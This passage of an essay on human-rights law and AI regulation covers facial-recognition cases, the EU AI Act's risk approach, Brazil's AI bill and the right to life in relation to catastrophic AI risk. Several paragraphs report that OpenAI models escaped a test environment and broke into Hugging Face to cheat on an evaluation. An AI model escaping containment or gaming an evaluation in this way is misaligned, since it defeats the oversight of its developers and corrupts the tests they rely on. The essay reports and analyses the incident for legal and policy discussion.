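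The court found violations of privacy and free expression, and ordered Russia to pay Glukhin €9,800 in damages and €6,400 in costs. By then Russia had left the Council of Europe and passed a law against carrying out new Strasbourg judgments. Moscow had connected more than 220,000 cameras to live facial recognition by 2022.

Cocito (2024) reads the judgment in *Glukhin v. Russia* as treating facial recognition as highly intrusive but not as incompatible with fundamental rights. The judges refused to rule on facial recognition in general, but *Glukhin* still sets a firmer limit than *Bridges*. Under it, a government could write exemplary rules on watchlists and camera locations and still violate the Convention by using facial recognition to track down a peaceful protester over missing paperwork.

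### The Metropolitan Police's rewritten policy

In April 2026 a court in London ruled on a better-drafted policy for live facial recognition, which the Metropolitan Police had adopted in September 2024. The policy allows the technology only at crime or missing-person hotspots, for protective security at places such as major events, or where specific intelligence suggests that a wanted person will be present. It also sets out who may go on a watchlist and requires senior officers to authorise each deployment and assess whether it is proportionate, including whether it might deter lawful protest.

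Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker, and Silkie Carlo, director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, challenged the policy. In February 2024 the software had matched Thompson with his brother, who was on a watchlist, and officers had threatened to arrest Thompson when he declined to give his fingerprints. Thompson and Carlo argued that the new policy still gave officers too much freedom to choose where to put the cameras and whom to look for.

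The High Court of Justice dismissed the claim in *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026). It held that the policy filled the gaps that had caused South Wales Police to lose its case, and that the policy's chain of command was "a far cry from the 'hunch'" of an individual officer. Thompson has said he intends to appeal.

The police's victory was narrower than it appears, because the claimants did not argue that the policy was disproportionate and the judges never considered whether London needs this much facial recognition. Proportionality may have been the claimants' best argument, since *Bridges* suggested that a court hearing a challenge to a general policy might consider the effect on everyone the cameras scan. The judges also excluded expert reports on the system's reach and effectiveness as irrelevant to the question before them. In *The legality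 of police live facial recognition policy*, Page (2026) regrets that the claimants barely raised discrimination. He also notes that the court declined to say how the policy would apply to permanent cameras because it considered the matter speculative.

Two months after the judgment, the Metropolitan Police announced plans to put fixed facial recognition cameras in the West End and Soho by the end of the year. SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) reported that more than 470,000 people passed such cameras in a six-month trial in Croydon, and that the police made 173 arrests, or about one for every 2,700 people. South Wales Police had taken about two years to scan a similar number of faces. The rights claims have brought clearer rules and closer supervision, but they have not reduced the number of people scanned.

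Parliament could still set limits on facial recognition. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition*, a consultation opened in December 2025, describes the current legal basis as a "patchwork" of common law, data protection and human-rights legislation. The government promised a new law in May 2026. Biometric Update's *UK Home Secretary pressed over delays to facial recognition legislation* later reported that the Home Secretary, Shabana Mahmood, was still "nailing down" the details while deployment continued to grow.

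### Who can sue, and when

All of these judgments came after the authorities had begun using the systems. South Wales Police had been scanning faces for three years when they lost. Glukhin waited almost four years after his arrest for a judgment. The Dutch government and its partners had used SyRI or its forerunners in 22 projects before the 2014 law took effect, and the claimants won six years later. A court can sometimes suspend a measure while it hears a case, but a claimant first has to know that the measure exists. This is one reason the EU AI Act sets requirements for many similar systems that apply before anyone uses them.

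Bridges knew about the cameras because the police used them openly. People whose files SyRI linked, or whom it reported as a risk, were not notified. The two writers who joined the case therefore could not show that SyRI had ever processed their data, and they lost their own claims. Only the organisations could continue, because Dutch law lets them sue in the public interest. Without them, the secrecy that made SyRI unlawful could also have protected it from challenge. In *Glukhin*, the Strasbourg court dealt with the problem by drawing conclusions from the government's silence, although Glukhin already knew that he had been arrested.

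Rulings like these affect the company that built the system only indirectly. In *Bridges*, the Court of Appeal held that the police could not delegate their equality duty. A police force that buys software therefore has to make its own reasonable enquiries about bias, and a supplier that refuses to answer them may lose the sale.

In a 2008 case about Britain's storage of DNA and fingerprints, the Strasbourg court said that a state claiming "a pioneer role in the development of new technologies" has a special responsibility to strike the right balance. On that view, a government racing to be first with a technology has to justify its use more carefully. The Hague District Court relied on this remark against the Netherlands, although the Dutch government had never claimed to be a pioneer with SyRI.

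## How regulation by risk differs from regulation by rights

In 2024 the European Union adopted the AI Act, which sets duties for companies and public bodies to meet before they sell or use many AI systems. The duties are stricter for systems that could do more harm. Under a rights test, whoever uses the system must instead be able to justify what they do to each person.

The two approaches often lead to similar results. For example, both set strict requirements for software that helps decide who gets welfare benefits. They differ most when a system works exactly as its owner intended, as facial recognition did when the Moscow police used it to find Nikolay Glukhin.

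### How the EU AI Act sorts AI systems

Under Article 1, the EU's AI Act aims to improve the EU's market for AI and to protect health, safety and fundamental rights. Foreign companies must comply if they sell AI systems in the EU or if people use the output there. But the Act does not apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it leaves out much of what governments compete over. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows the text as the EU amended it in July 2026.

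The Act prohibits some practices outright, such as building a face-recognition database by indiscriminately scraping photographs from the internet, or predicting solely from a personality profile that someone will commit a crime. The July amendments raised the number of prohibitions from eight to ten, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The new ones concern AI systems that produce sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026) gives their starting date as 2 December 2026.

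Several prohibitions have exceptions. Employers may not use AI to infer workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. Police may use live facial recognition in public places only to look for missing people and victims of certain crimes, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in listed crimes with a maximum sentence of at least four years. Glukhin's offence, which carried a fine, would not have qualified. National law must also permit the use, and a court or independent authority must find each use necessary and proportionate. The EU therefore relied on the test that human-rights courts apply for one of the most intrusive uses of AI.

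High-risk systems rank below the prohibited ones, and a company may sell them if it meets a long list of requirements. Some are high-risk because they are part of a product that already needs an independent safety check, such as a lift or a medical device. Others are high-risk because of their use, and an annex to the Act lists these uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as benefits and credit, policing, migration, and the courts and elections.

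Most of the duties fall on the "provider", usually the company that develops the system. It must manage the system's risks, check the data for bias, write technical documentation and make human oversight possible. The "deployer", who uses the system, has fewer duties. Most of these rules do not apply yet because in July the EU postponed them by 16 months for the listed uses and 12 months for products.

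The EU regulates the remaining systems lightly. Companies must tell people when they are talking to a chatbot, and must label deepfakes. For spam filters and film recommendations, the Act only encourages voluntary codes of conduct. General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have separate rules, which are strictest for models that pose a "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model is capable of posing such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

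### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

Article 3(2) of the EU AI Act defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm, but gives no method for combining them. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) note in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* that the European Commission has not supplied one either, although companies will have to make this calculation, or something like it, at two important points.

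The first is classification, where Article 6(3) lets a provider declare that a listed system is not high-risk because it poses no significant risk of harm. The system must do something limited, such as performing a narrow procedural task or improving work that a person has already finished. A tool that finds duplicate job applications would probably qualify. The provider has to write down its reasons before selling the system and show them to the authorities on request, but nobody has to approve them beforehand.

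The one firm limit is that a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, so the provider of a system like SyRI, the Dutch welfare-fraud system, could not have used this exemption. SyRI might still have fallen outside the Act altogether, because the Act covers only software that infers how to produce its output. The Dutch government described SyRI as a simple decision tree, and if officials had written all its rules by hand, it might not count as AI. The Hague court did not have to settle this, because the right to private life applies whatever technology a government uses.

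Companies will also have to judge risk when they design a high-risk system. Article 9 requires the provider to identify risks to health, safety and fundamental rights and to reduce them until the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable". The Act does not specify how much risk is acceptable.

The duty also covers only risks that a provider can reasonably reduce through better design or technical information. Better design can make a face-recognition system less likely to pick out the wrong person, but it can do little for a peaceful protester whom the police have correctly identified, because the harm to him comes from the purpose of the search.

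### The fundamental rights impact assessment

The EU addresses this problem mainly through Article 27, which requires some deployers to assess how a high-risk system will affect fundamental rights before using it. The deployer can do this better than the developer, who may not know whom a police force intends to look for. In the 2024 text, as given in Springlex's *Article 27 Fundamental rights impact assessment for high-risk AI systems*, the duty falls on public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and anyone who uses AI to assess people's credit or price their life or health insurance. Systems for running critical infrastructure are exempt.

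The deployer must describe how it will use the system, for how long and how often, whom this is likely to affect and how it might harm them. It must also explain how people will supervise the system and what will happen if something goes wrong, including how to complain. It then notifies the regulator. Consulting others is optional, since the Act's preamble, quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27*, says only that deployers "could" involve representatives of the people affected, independent experts and civil society groups.

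The assessment required by Article 27 would have been an improvement for a system like SyRI. Dutch officials would have had to write down whom the system might harm and how, and a regulator could have examined what they wrote. But Article 27 does not require the regulator to approve the assessment, or the deployer to give up the system if the findings are bad. It also does not cover most private employers, even though hiring software is on the high-risk list.

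The assessment could become a form to fill in. According to the text published by DATUREX, a German data protection consultancy, the EU's AI Office must produce a questionnaire, with an automated tool, so that deployers can comply "in a simplified manner". If a deployer's data protection impact assessment already covers some of the same issues, the new assessment only has to complement it. These provisions save work, and a small town council may well need a template. But a questionnaire can establish whether the council needed the system only if somebody is willing to answer that it didn't.

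### Two systems with the same score

The most obvious way to combine probability and severity is to multiply them. If a system could cause several kinds of harm, its expected risk is the sum

Expected risk = Σ P(E) × s(E)

where E is a harmful event, P(E) is its probability and s(E) is its severity.

Suppose a city uses software to flag possible welfare fraud, and an online shop uses software to recommend products. The numbers are invented. Each person the city screens has a 2% chance of a wrongful flag that stops their benefits, a harm rated 50 on a severity scale from 0 to 100. Each shopper has a 50% chance of buying something slightly worse than they would otherwise have chosen, a harm rated 2.

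| | Welfare-fraud flag | Shopping tool |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of harm to each person | 2% | 50% |
| Severity of the harm | 50 | 2 |
| Expected risk | 0.02 × 50 = 1 | 0.50 × 2 = 1 |
| Severity first, with a threshold of 20 | Goes on to the next stage | Drops out |
| Probability first, with a threshold of 10% | Drops out | Goes on to the next stage |
| Rights test | Was each person treated lawfully, and can they get redress? | Does the tool interfere with a right at all? |

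A regulator who looked only at expected risk would treat the two systems alike. Gasiola and colleagues call this a blind spot, because a very severe harm can be overlooked if it is improbable enough. Under the "severity-first" rule they prefer, the regulator first assesses the harm's severity and estimates its probability only if the severity reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 20, the regulator would examine the fraud flag and ignore the shopping tool. A regulator who started with probability could do the opposite with the same figures.

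The figures also depend on the assessor's choices. Severity has no natural unit, so another assessor might give a wrongful flag 40 instead of 50. The fraud system would then score 0.8 and rank below the shopping tool. Probability depends on what counts as the event. If each person has a 2% chance of being wrongly flagged and the errors are independent, a city that screens 100 people has an 87% chance of wrongly flagging at least one. If it screens 10,000, it should expect to wrongly flag about 200.

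A court applying a rights test would first ask whether clear law allowed the city to search a claimant's files, whether the search was necessary, whether its effect on her was proportionate and whether she could challenge the result. A mistake would not automatically violate her rights, just as police do not always break the law when they question an innocent person. If the city checked her case quickly, explained the flag and kept paying her in the meantime, it might have acted lawfully. If it stopped her benefits without explanation, it could not justify that by showing that the software was right about most other people.

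Those other people might also have a complaint, because the city searched everyone's files. Under the European Convention on Human Rights, such a search can interfere with private life even when nothing else happens. The expected-risk calculation leaves this out unless somebody counts the search itself as a harm.

Different improvements also count as progress under the two methods. If the city halved its error rate, expected risk would fall from 1 to 0.5, but about 100 of the 10,000 people would still lose their benefits wrongly, and without an explanation or an appeal their legal position would be no better than before. A quick appeal could help them more than better software. But a rights test is little help to a regulator with a small staff who must decide which of thousands of AI systems to inspect first, which is hard to do without some estimate of risk.

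### Can rights be weighed against business interests?

Shortly before the Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, the digital rights organisation Access Now argued in *The EU should regulate AI on the basis of rights, not risks* that the whole risk-based approach was a mistake. It wrote that human rights "cannot be put in a balance with companies' interests". It also made the practical objection that companies which assess the risks of their own products have a reason to play them down.

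The organisation also argued that regulators will miss a dangerous system if somebody has wrongly classified it as low-risk, and that some systems are incompatible with human rights however carefully a company designs them. One example was software that guesses people's gender from their faces, which many would regard as trivial but which misclassifies transgender people. Speaking of "risk" in such cases suggests that safeguards could reduce it to a tolerable level.

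Access Now proposed that anyone who wants to develop or use an AI system should have to show, in a compulsory human rights impact assessment, that it does not violate rights. This would apply to every system in the public and private sectors, and risk grading would at most help decide what should follow. The EU later adopted a narrower version, in which the prohibitions have exceptions and only some deployers must carry out assessments.

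Leufer, Hidvegi and Zornetta reach a similar conclusion about the finished Act in *The Pitfalls of the European Union's Risk-Based Approach to Digital Rulemaking*. They argue that the Act protects human rights less effectively because it departs from the EU's earlier rights-based laws, and they expect other countries to copy it. Daniel Leufer works for Access Now and Fanny Hidvegi used to lead its European policy work, so they are not independent sources.

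Both texts present the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, as the better model. It is rights-based because it gives individuals legal claims they can use themselves. People can ask an organisation for a copy of their data, have errors corrected, object to some uses and claim compensation. These rights do not depend on how risky the use is. Access Now quotes a statement by the EU's data protection authorities that organisations should respect them "regardless of the level of the risks".

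The AI Act gives individuals much less. They can complain to a regulator and ask a deployer to explain some decisions it made using a high-risk system, but the Act contains no general right to compensation. A person who wants redress will often also have to rely on the GDPR, equality law or the constitution, all of which continue to apply.

However, the GDPR also contains a good deal of risk regulation. As Gasiola and colleagues note, several of its articles refer to the likelihood and severity of risks to people's rights, and organisations must adjust their security and other safeguards accordingly. Access Now accepts this, but says that risk affects how an organisation complies, not whether people have rights.

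The law that Access Now recommends contains a provision that is more awkward for the organization. It allows a company to use personal data without consent for its own "legitimate interests", unless the person's interests or rights override them. This means weighing the company's interests against the individual's rights.

European law does allow rights to be balanced. Most rights permit proportionate limits, and the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights also recognises a freedom to conduct a business. When the EU prohibited AI systems that make non-consensual sexual images, it had to justify interfering with that freedom and with freedom of expression. Legislators weighed both freedoms against the rights of the people depicted and concluded, in the preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), that the new prohibitions have a basis in law, protect the rights of others, respect the essence of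 both freedoms and are proportionate.

Access Now's argument is partly right. Courts do not weigh absolute rights at all, and when they weigh other rights, they require the interfering party to justify the interference rather than treating the right as just another factor. Unlike a company assessing its own product, a court also has no stake in the result. The better objection to the Act is that it lets interested parties do too much of the weighing, at least at first.

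Some legal scholars make a different objection, that it makes no sense to measure violations on a scale because an act either violates a right or doesn't. This is true of the final verdict, but judges have to decide how serious an interference was before they can decide whether it was proportionate. The Court of Appeal thought the Cardiff cameras had a negligible effect on Edward Bridges, and the Strasbourg court thought the search for Glukhin was highly intrusive. Those are judgments of degree, although neither court put a number on them.

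### Product safety, stricter grading and "risk hacking"

Much of the Act's awkwardness comes from its mixed origins. Almada and Petit (2025), in *The EU AI Act*, describe it as a hybrid of two traditions in EU law, product safety and the protection of fundamental rights, and warn that the combination can fail if it ignores the differences between them. Product safety law works well for a toaster because the manufacturer can test it in advance, and a toaster that is safe in the test will be safe in almost any kitchen. But a police force could use the same face-recognition software lawfully to find a missing child and unlawfully to find a peaceful protester, and the manufacturer can't determine by testing the software how the police will use it.

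Some critics make the opposite complaint, that the EU has not graded risk strictly enough. They argue that regulators should spend their limited resources where the danger is greatest, and that a rule which burdens harmless software can deprive people of its benefits. By that standard, the Act is rather crude. Its high-risk list starts from broad areas of use, so the maker of a tool that only tidies up the language of a document may have to explain why the tool is harmless. Yet a health application that patients rely on can escape nearly all the requirements if it does not count as a medical device.

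These critics want the Commission to revise the list using evidence of actual harm, and to weigh a system's benefits separately against its risks. The Commission must already consider benefits when it adds a use to the list, but only as one criterion among many. In July 2026 the EU moved closer to the critics' position by narrowing the definition of a "safety component". The EU said the old wording could make more systems high-risk than their danger justified. An AI feature that only makes a machine more convenient to use no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health or safety.

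But the difficulty with rights would remain even with better evidence. Several of the criteria for extending the list have little to do with probability. The Commission must consider whether people can opt out of the system, whether they are much less powerful than the organisation using it, whether they could reverse the outcome, and whether existing law gives them redress. A human-rights lawyer would ask the same questions, but a purely statistical approach would have trouble including them.

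Gasiola and colleagues try to reconcile the two methods by reading the Act as two balancing decisions. In the first, legislators weigh the possible harm to people's rights against the purpose of the system. This explains why an employer may use emotion recognition for safety but not to monitor morale. In the second, they weigh the remaining risk against the cost of regulating it, including costs to companies and authorities. They then prohibit the system, impose duties to reduce the risk, or accept the remaining risk.

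They also find evidence that the Act puts the severity of harm before its probability. Its general prohibition on live facial recognition by police applies regardless of how often the cameras make mistakes, and the high-risk list consists of uses that could do serious harm. Probability is considered later, when a provider argues that its own system is harmless. This evidence is good but not entirely consistent, because an authority that allows police to use live facial recognition must consider the probability of harm as well as its seriousness.

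One proposal for measuring severity is to rank harms instead of pricing them. If judges repeatedly decide that data protection outweighs business freedom in certain circumstances, their decisions can be used to work out a rough order of importance. Its proponents admit that money is a poor unit for measuring harm to free expression or democracy. Courts do sometimes award money for violations of rights. EU judges awarded €400 to a man whose data the Commission had unlawfully sent abroad, but that sum compensated him for one transfer and was not meant as a general valuation of privacy.

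This reading makes the Act more coherent and is probably the best one for a regulator to apply. It would not satisfy Access Now, since the cost to companies still counts in the second step. It also remains a method for deciding which kinds of system to regulate, so it cannot establish whether the city acted lawfully toward the woman who lost her benefits.

Gasiola and colleagues warn of "risk hacking", in which companies choose whichever interpretation of risk gives them the fewest duties. A company that tests its product on very few people may see no harm and report a probability of zero. If the hypothetical fraud flag harms 2% of people, a company that tested it on 30 would have about a 55% chance of seeing no harm. A cautious assessor would assume a rate of nearly 10%, which such a small test cannot rule out, and the score would rise from zero to almost 5.

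Gasiola and colleagues recommend making companies report estimates under several interpretations, so that they cannot just pick the lowest. They do not show that companies are already manipulating their risk estimates, and most of the high-risk duties do not apply yet. But the incentive is clear, and competition strengthens it, because a company that classifies its product honestly may bear costs that a less honest rival avoids. Missing evidence can also count in a company's favour when it assesses its own risk, whereas it counted against the government in the SyRI case.

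### Brazil's unfinished bill

Legislators can combine the two methods. Brazil's AI bill, number 2,338 of 2023, grades systems by risk and gives rights to the people they affect. According to Brownpipe's *Senado aprova marco regulatório para inteligência artificial no Brasil*, the Senate's version prohibits systems of "excessive risk", such as autonomous weapons, and sets stricter rules for high-risk uses such as medical diagnosis and border control. It leaves social media algorithms off the high-risk list, which caused controversy.

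Under the Senate's text, everyone has a right to know that they are dealing with an AI system and a right not to suffer unlawful discrimination, whatever the level of risk. People affected by a high-risk system can also demand an explanation, contest the decision and request human review. The woman with the wrongful fraud flag would therefore have claims of her own, without depending on a regulator to take an interest in her case. But her strongest claims would still depend on the system being classified as high-risk.

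The bill is not yet law. The Senate approved it unanimously on 10 December 2024, but it stalled in the lower house, the Chamber of Deputies. TozziniFreire's *Without A Legal Framework, ANPD And Sectoral Regulators Advance AI Regulation* (2026) reports that the Chamber's president had agreed on a vote for 27 May 2026, but that political deadlock and the electoral calendar prevented it. In July, Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) reported that Congress had postponed the vote until after the elections. As of late August, the vote still had no date.

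The Chamber could also change the bill substantially, which would send it back to the Senate, according to Barbieri Advogados' *Brazil's AI Act*. Meanwhile, Brazilian regulators have been writing rules for their own sectors. The Federal Council of Medicine adopted a resolution, due to take effect on 26 August 2026, that leaves the final decision on diagnosis and treatment to the doctor and forbids AI systems from communicating a diagnosis directly to a patient.

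## Whether human-rights law covers catastrophic risk from AI

Edward Bridges and Nikolay Glukhin each sued over something the police had already done to them. The gravest fears about AI are that people will lose control of very capable systems, or use them to kill on a huge scale. Either may never happen, but if it did, it could affect everyone at once and leave no court to hear a complaint.

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) point out in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that neither the EU AI Act nor the Council of Europe's AI treaty directly addresses the risk of human extinction. They argue that the right to life still requires states to act on that risk.

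### The duty to protect life

Under the right to life in the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, states must not kill people arbitrarily, and they also have a positive obligation to protect people from others. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the Covenant, set out how far this obligation goes in its 2018 *General comment No. 36*. Courts take such comments seriously, but the comments do not bind states.

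The Committee wrote that states must protect life from "all reasonably foreseeable threats", including threats from private companies, and that a state can breach this duty even if nobody dies. States must also ensure that companies based in their territory respect the right to life of people abroad when the companies' activities have a direct and reasonably foreseeable effect on them. On that reading, a government that hosts an AI laboratory has duties to people abroad whom the laboratory's models might kill. The Committee did not discuss AI apart from autonomous weapons, but it listed massive cyberattacks among the disasters for which states should prepare.

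In 1984 the UN Human Rights Committee applied the right to life to a technology that could kill millions, describing nuclear weapons as "among the greatest threats to the right to life". The nuclear powers kept their arsenals, so this precedent is better evidence of the right's scope than of its power to restrain anyone.

The duty is one of due diligence, so a state must take reasonable measures but does not have to guarantee the result. The Committee added that these measures should not impose "disproportionate burdens" on the state. A government in a race could argue that holding back its own laboratories while a rival's carry on would burden it heavily and save nobody. That is a serious argument against a unilateral halt, but a much weaker one against testing models for dangerous capabilities or requiring companies to report incidents, which are far less burdensome.

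It is harder to settle whether a catastrophe is foreseeable enough. In a 1998 case about police protection, the European Court of Human Rights asked whether the authorities knew, or should have known, of a "real and immediate risk to the life" of particular people. Extinction by AI would probably fail that test. Druzin and colleagues argue that the law has since moved beyond it. They cite cases from the same court about dangerous activities, such as running a rubbish tip or a reservoir near people's homes. In those cases, the state had to regulate everything from licensing to supervision. They also cite a 2022 case in which the UN committee considered the danger that rising seas would pose to Torres Strait Islanders in 10 to 15 years.

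These precedents help less than they seem to. The Istanbul case came only after a methane explosion at the rubbish tip had killed 39 people, two years after experts warned the authorities of that danger. The Islanders won on other grounds but lost on the right to life, partly because the Committee thought Australia still had time to protect them. Relying on there still being time is risky with AI. Druzin and colleagues warn that people may have only one chance to keep control of a superhuman system, whereas climate change allows some trial and error.

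Proponents of a human-rights approach rely on the precautionary principle, which holds that when damage could be irreversible, scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone protection. The strong form of the principle would require developers to understand a product's dangers before selling it, while the weak form allows states to regulate but does not require them to. A UN committee asked states to "pay due regard" to precaution, but only in a paragraph about the environment. A binding duty to take precautions against AI would be an extension of existing law, though a reasonable one.

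Critics such as the legal scholar John McGinnis object that AI's benefits are certain while its existential risks are speculative, so regulation of those risks should wait until regulators know more. Druzin and colleagues respond by citing Cass Sunstein, a leading critic of the precautionary principle who still accepts it for potential catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. This is a good answer to McGinnis, but it would justify precautions against almost any imaginable disaster, so a court would still want evidence.

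In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on an evaluation. After that, a government could hardly claim that serious harm from an escaped AI system was unforeseeable. Extinction would be a far greater harm, and experts disagree about how likely it is. But a court could find that a state has a duty to prevent smaller disasters without settling that disagreement, and many of the same precautions would also help against the largest ones.

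### What the climate rulings add

Courts have dealt with future harm to everyone most fully in climate change cases. In *Case of Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (2024), an association of older Swiss women and four individual women complained to the European Court of Human Rights that their government was doing too little to protect them from global warming.

The four women lost because the Court counted individuals as victims only if they showed that climate change affected them with unusual intensity. The Court kept its rule against complaints on behalf of the general public but let the association sue. Sefkow-Werner notes in *Consistent Inconsistencies in the ECtHR’s Approach to Victim Status and Locus Standi* that the criteria for the association were mostly formal. The Court then found that critical gaps in Switzerland's framework for cutting emissions violated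 the right to private and family life, which it applied instead of the right to life. The Swiss parliament later rejected the ruling.

A group of worried citizens in London or Paris could form a similar association about AI, but it would meet several obstacles:

- The Court based its approach to standing on the special features of climate change, and it might not extend that approach to AI.
- Judges can compare a country's climate plans with a carbon budget, the amount it can still emit. Nobody has a comparable figure for AI.
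- On the same day, the Court rejected a complaint by six young Portuguese people against 32 other countries, because they were outside those countries' jurisdiction. A Norwegian would therefore struggle to sue Britain over a laboratory in London. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights takes a broader view of environmental damage across borders, but the United States does not accept its jurisdiction.

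AI is an easier case than climate change in one respect. Every country contributes to global warming, so each can argue that its own share makes little difference. Only a few companies, most of them in the United States and China, build the most powerful AI models, so their governments could not easily make that argument.

In July 2025 the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, issued an advisory opinion on climate change. Because it was advisory, no claimant had to prove harm, but the opinion is not binding. Le Moli (2026) explains in *The Right to Health in the Age of Climate Accountability* that the judges unanimously found a "stringent" duty of due diligence in customary law, and a duty to cooperate continuously and in good faith. These duties go beyond the Paris Agreement. A state that breaches them may have to pay compensation, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin.

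The duty to cooperate could matter most in an AI race. If it applied, a government defending its inaction would have to show that it had tried in good faith to agree on limits with its rivals. It could not simply say that they would carry on. The dialogue that the United States and China set up in September 2026 might count as a start.

But the judges relied on climate treaties and on a long-established rule against causing serious environmental damage to other states. They also had agreed science, including a World Health Organization warning, noted by Le Moli, that climate change may be the greatest threat to health this century. AI has no comparable set of treaties, and scientists do not agree on the size of the danger. Even the climate opinion met resistance when the UN General Assembly endorsed it in May 2026. One speaker called the Court's approach an overreach into state sovereignty,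 according to SDG Knowledge Hub's *UN Initiates Follow-up to ICJ Opinion on Climate Change*.

No state appears to have proposed asking the International Court of Justice for an opinion on AI, though the UN General Assembly may ask it for one on any legal question (International Court of Justice press release, 2024). The closest idea, in Opinio Juris' *Enforcing an AI Moratorium* (2025), is to draw lessons from the International Criminal Court for enforcing a future treaty on advanced AI.

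No country has a veto in the UN General Assembly, and a small one can lead a request for an advisory opinion. Vanuatu, a Pacific island state, led the request on climate change, which the Assembly adopted by consensus after several rounds of informal talks, according to the Sabin Center's *Request for an advisory opinion on the obligations of States*. A country with no AI laboratory could do the same for AI. The risk is that the International Court of Justice might answer that states owe each other very little, and governments in the AI race would cite that answer.

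### Negative rights as limits on AI systems

Duties on governments help only if governments act on them. Bajgar and Horenovsky (2022), in *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation*, propose building respect for rights into AI systems as well. They limit this to negative rights, such as the right not to be killed or tortured, which protect people from interference. Positive rights entitle people to receive something, such as education, and it would make little sense to require every AI system to provide it. They also expect governments to agree on negative rights more easily, since even authoritarian ones do not want dangerous AI harming people in their streets.

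The owner of an AI system would choose its goal, and human rights would limit how the system pursued it. An international convention would list the protected rights. Bajgar and Horenovsky define a behaviour as respecting human rights if a designated court would judge that it does. The system would learn to predict these judgments from thousands of past cases, and would discard any plan it expected the court to condemn. Only a small minority of cases would go to the court itself.

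This gives engineers something definite to train and test for, which the phrase "human values" does not. It could also work in situations that no legislator foresaw. Bajgar and Horenovsky say that it is only part of a solution, that they offer no finished technical method, and that some of their arguments assume AI systems can predict the effects of their actions well. They also leave out military uses, a large omission when states compete partly for military advantage.

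Uncertainty creates a further difficulty, since almost any plan has some tiny chance of killing someone and a ban on all risk would paralyse the system. Bajgar and Horenovsky suggest attaching a very high but finite penalty to violations, which the system would include in its ordinary calculations. In the simplest version, it would go ahead with a plan when

V > p × F

where V is the plan's value to the owner, p is the probability of a violation and F is the penalty. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a plan worth $10 million has a one-in-a-thousand chance of violating someone's right to life, and that the penalty is $1 billion. The expected penalty is $1 million, so the system goes ahead.

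This is hard to reconcile with Bajgar and Horenovsky's principle that AI systems should never be allowed to violate human rights in pursuit of their goals. The calculation is least suitable for extinction, because nobody would be left to impose the penalty. A fixed limit on the probability of killing people would be safer, though somebody would have to choose the limit and the system would have to estimate the probability correctly.

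An AI system could also predict a court's judgment perfectly and still act against it. OpenAI's models had almost certainly learned from their training data that breaking into another company's computers is illegal. Getting a system to act on what it has learned is a central part of the alignment problem, and Bajgar and Horenovsky do not solve it. Their method also would not necessarily prevent a gradual loss of control, in which people hand over one decision after another to AI until they cannot take them back, because each step might be lawful.

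Bajgar and Horenovsky's proposal may be more useful politically. They hope that people with different worries about AI can support the same rules, because human rights apply to both current and future systems.

### The quarrel over priorities

So far, many rights advocates have treated the AI safety community as a rival for attention. In *Why human rights must be at the core of AI governance*, Access Now complains that groups concerned with existential risk distract the public from real harms such as AI-powered surveillance and online abuse. It describes even the moderate groups as "radically utilitarian" and so at odds with human rights. Just Security's *Beyond AI Safety Narratives*, also written by rights advocates, adds that the debate leaves out the people whom AI is most likely to harm, including migrants, disabled people and the poor.

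The charge of utilitarianism has some basis. If someone multiplies probabilities by deaths, a one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people counts as 8,000 deaths and can outweigh much present injustice. A rights lawyer would not accept that as a reason to leave a wrongly accused benefit claimant without an appeal. But people can worry about extinction without reasoning this way. Druzin and colleagues, for example, argue from the right to life.

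Access Now also dismissed the fears as "science fiction risks that will never materialize". That was overconfident, and it looks more so since the Hugging Face break-in, in which an AI system escaped its developer's control. The risk of extinction is still disputed.

In *Who Is AI Risk For?*, written after the break-in, Domino and Weedon (2026) make a more careful case. They object to treating risk as a property of the AI model because this leaves responsibility with the laboratories and their technical experts and sidelines accountability and rights. The independent investigators of the break-in described several human decisions that contributed to it, but treated governance as outside their remit. OpenAI later acknowledged that one of its teams had noticed an agent from the experiment reaching the internet in May.

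Domino and Weedon's other example is Washington's restriction on Anthropic's models in June, for which officials gave no clear process or standard of evidence. A human-rights lawyer would have asked what law allowed the restriction and how anyone could challenge it. These examples show that people can discuss dangerous models while neglecting accountability, but not that fear of catastrophe caused the neglect, since companies and governments have other reasons to avoid awkward questions.

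People who worry about catastrophe answer that a right to life means little if humans lose control of AI. The UN Human Rights Committee calls effective protection of life "the prerequisite for the enjoyment of all other human rights". An essay in Persuasion argues that time is short, because better algorithms and chips could soon make superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) too easy to build for anyone to monitor. It calls for the United States to ban superintelligence at home and seek an international agreement against it.

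This is a convincing reason to act on catastrophic risk now, but it does not justify delaying remedies for people who are being harmed in other ways today, such as someone the police wrongly arrest. Safety measures can also threaten rights, for example if governments monitor computing so closely that they can see what ordinary users do with it. The rights test would apply to that monitoring as well.

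### Rules both sides want

The two camps disagree more about priorities than about rules. The advocates in Just Security want mandatory transparency, human rights due diligence from a system's design to its withdrawal, and liability that courts and oversight bodies can enforce. Druzin and colleagues want states to keep assessing the risks of AI, to license and supervise its development, and to prosecute those responsible for deadly attacks by AI systems. In his September letter, Volker Türk combined demands from both sides.

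| Shared demand | What rights advocates want from it | What people worried about catastrophe want from it |
|---|---|---|
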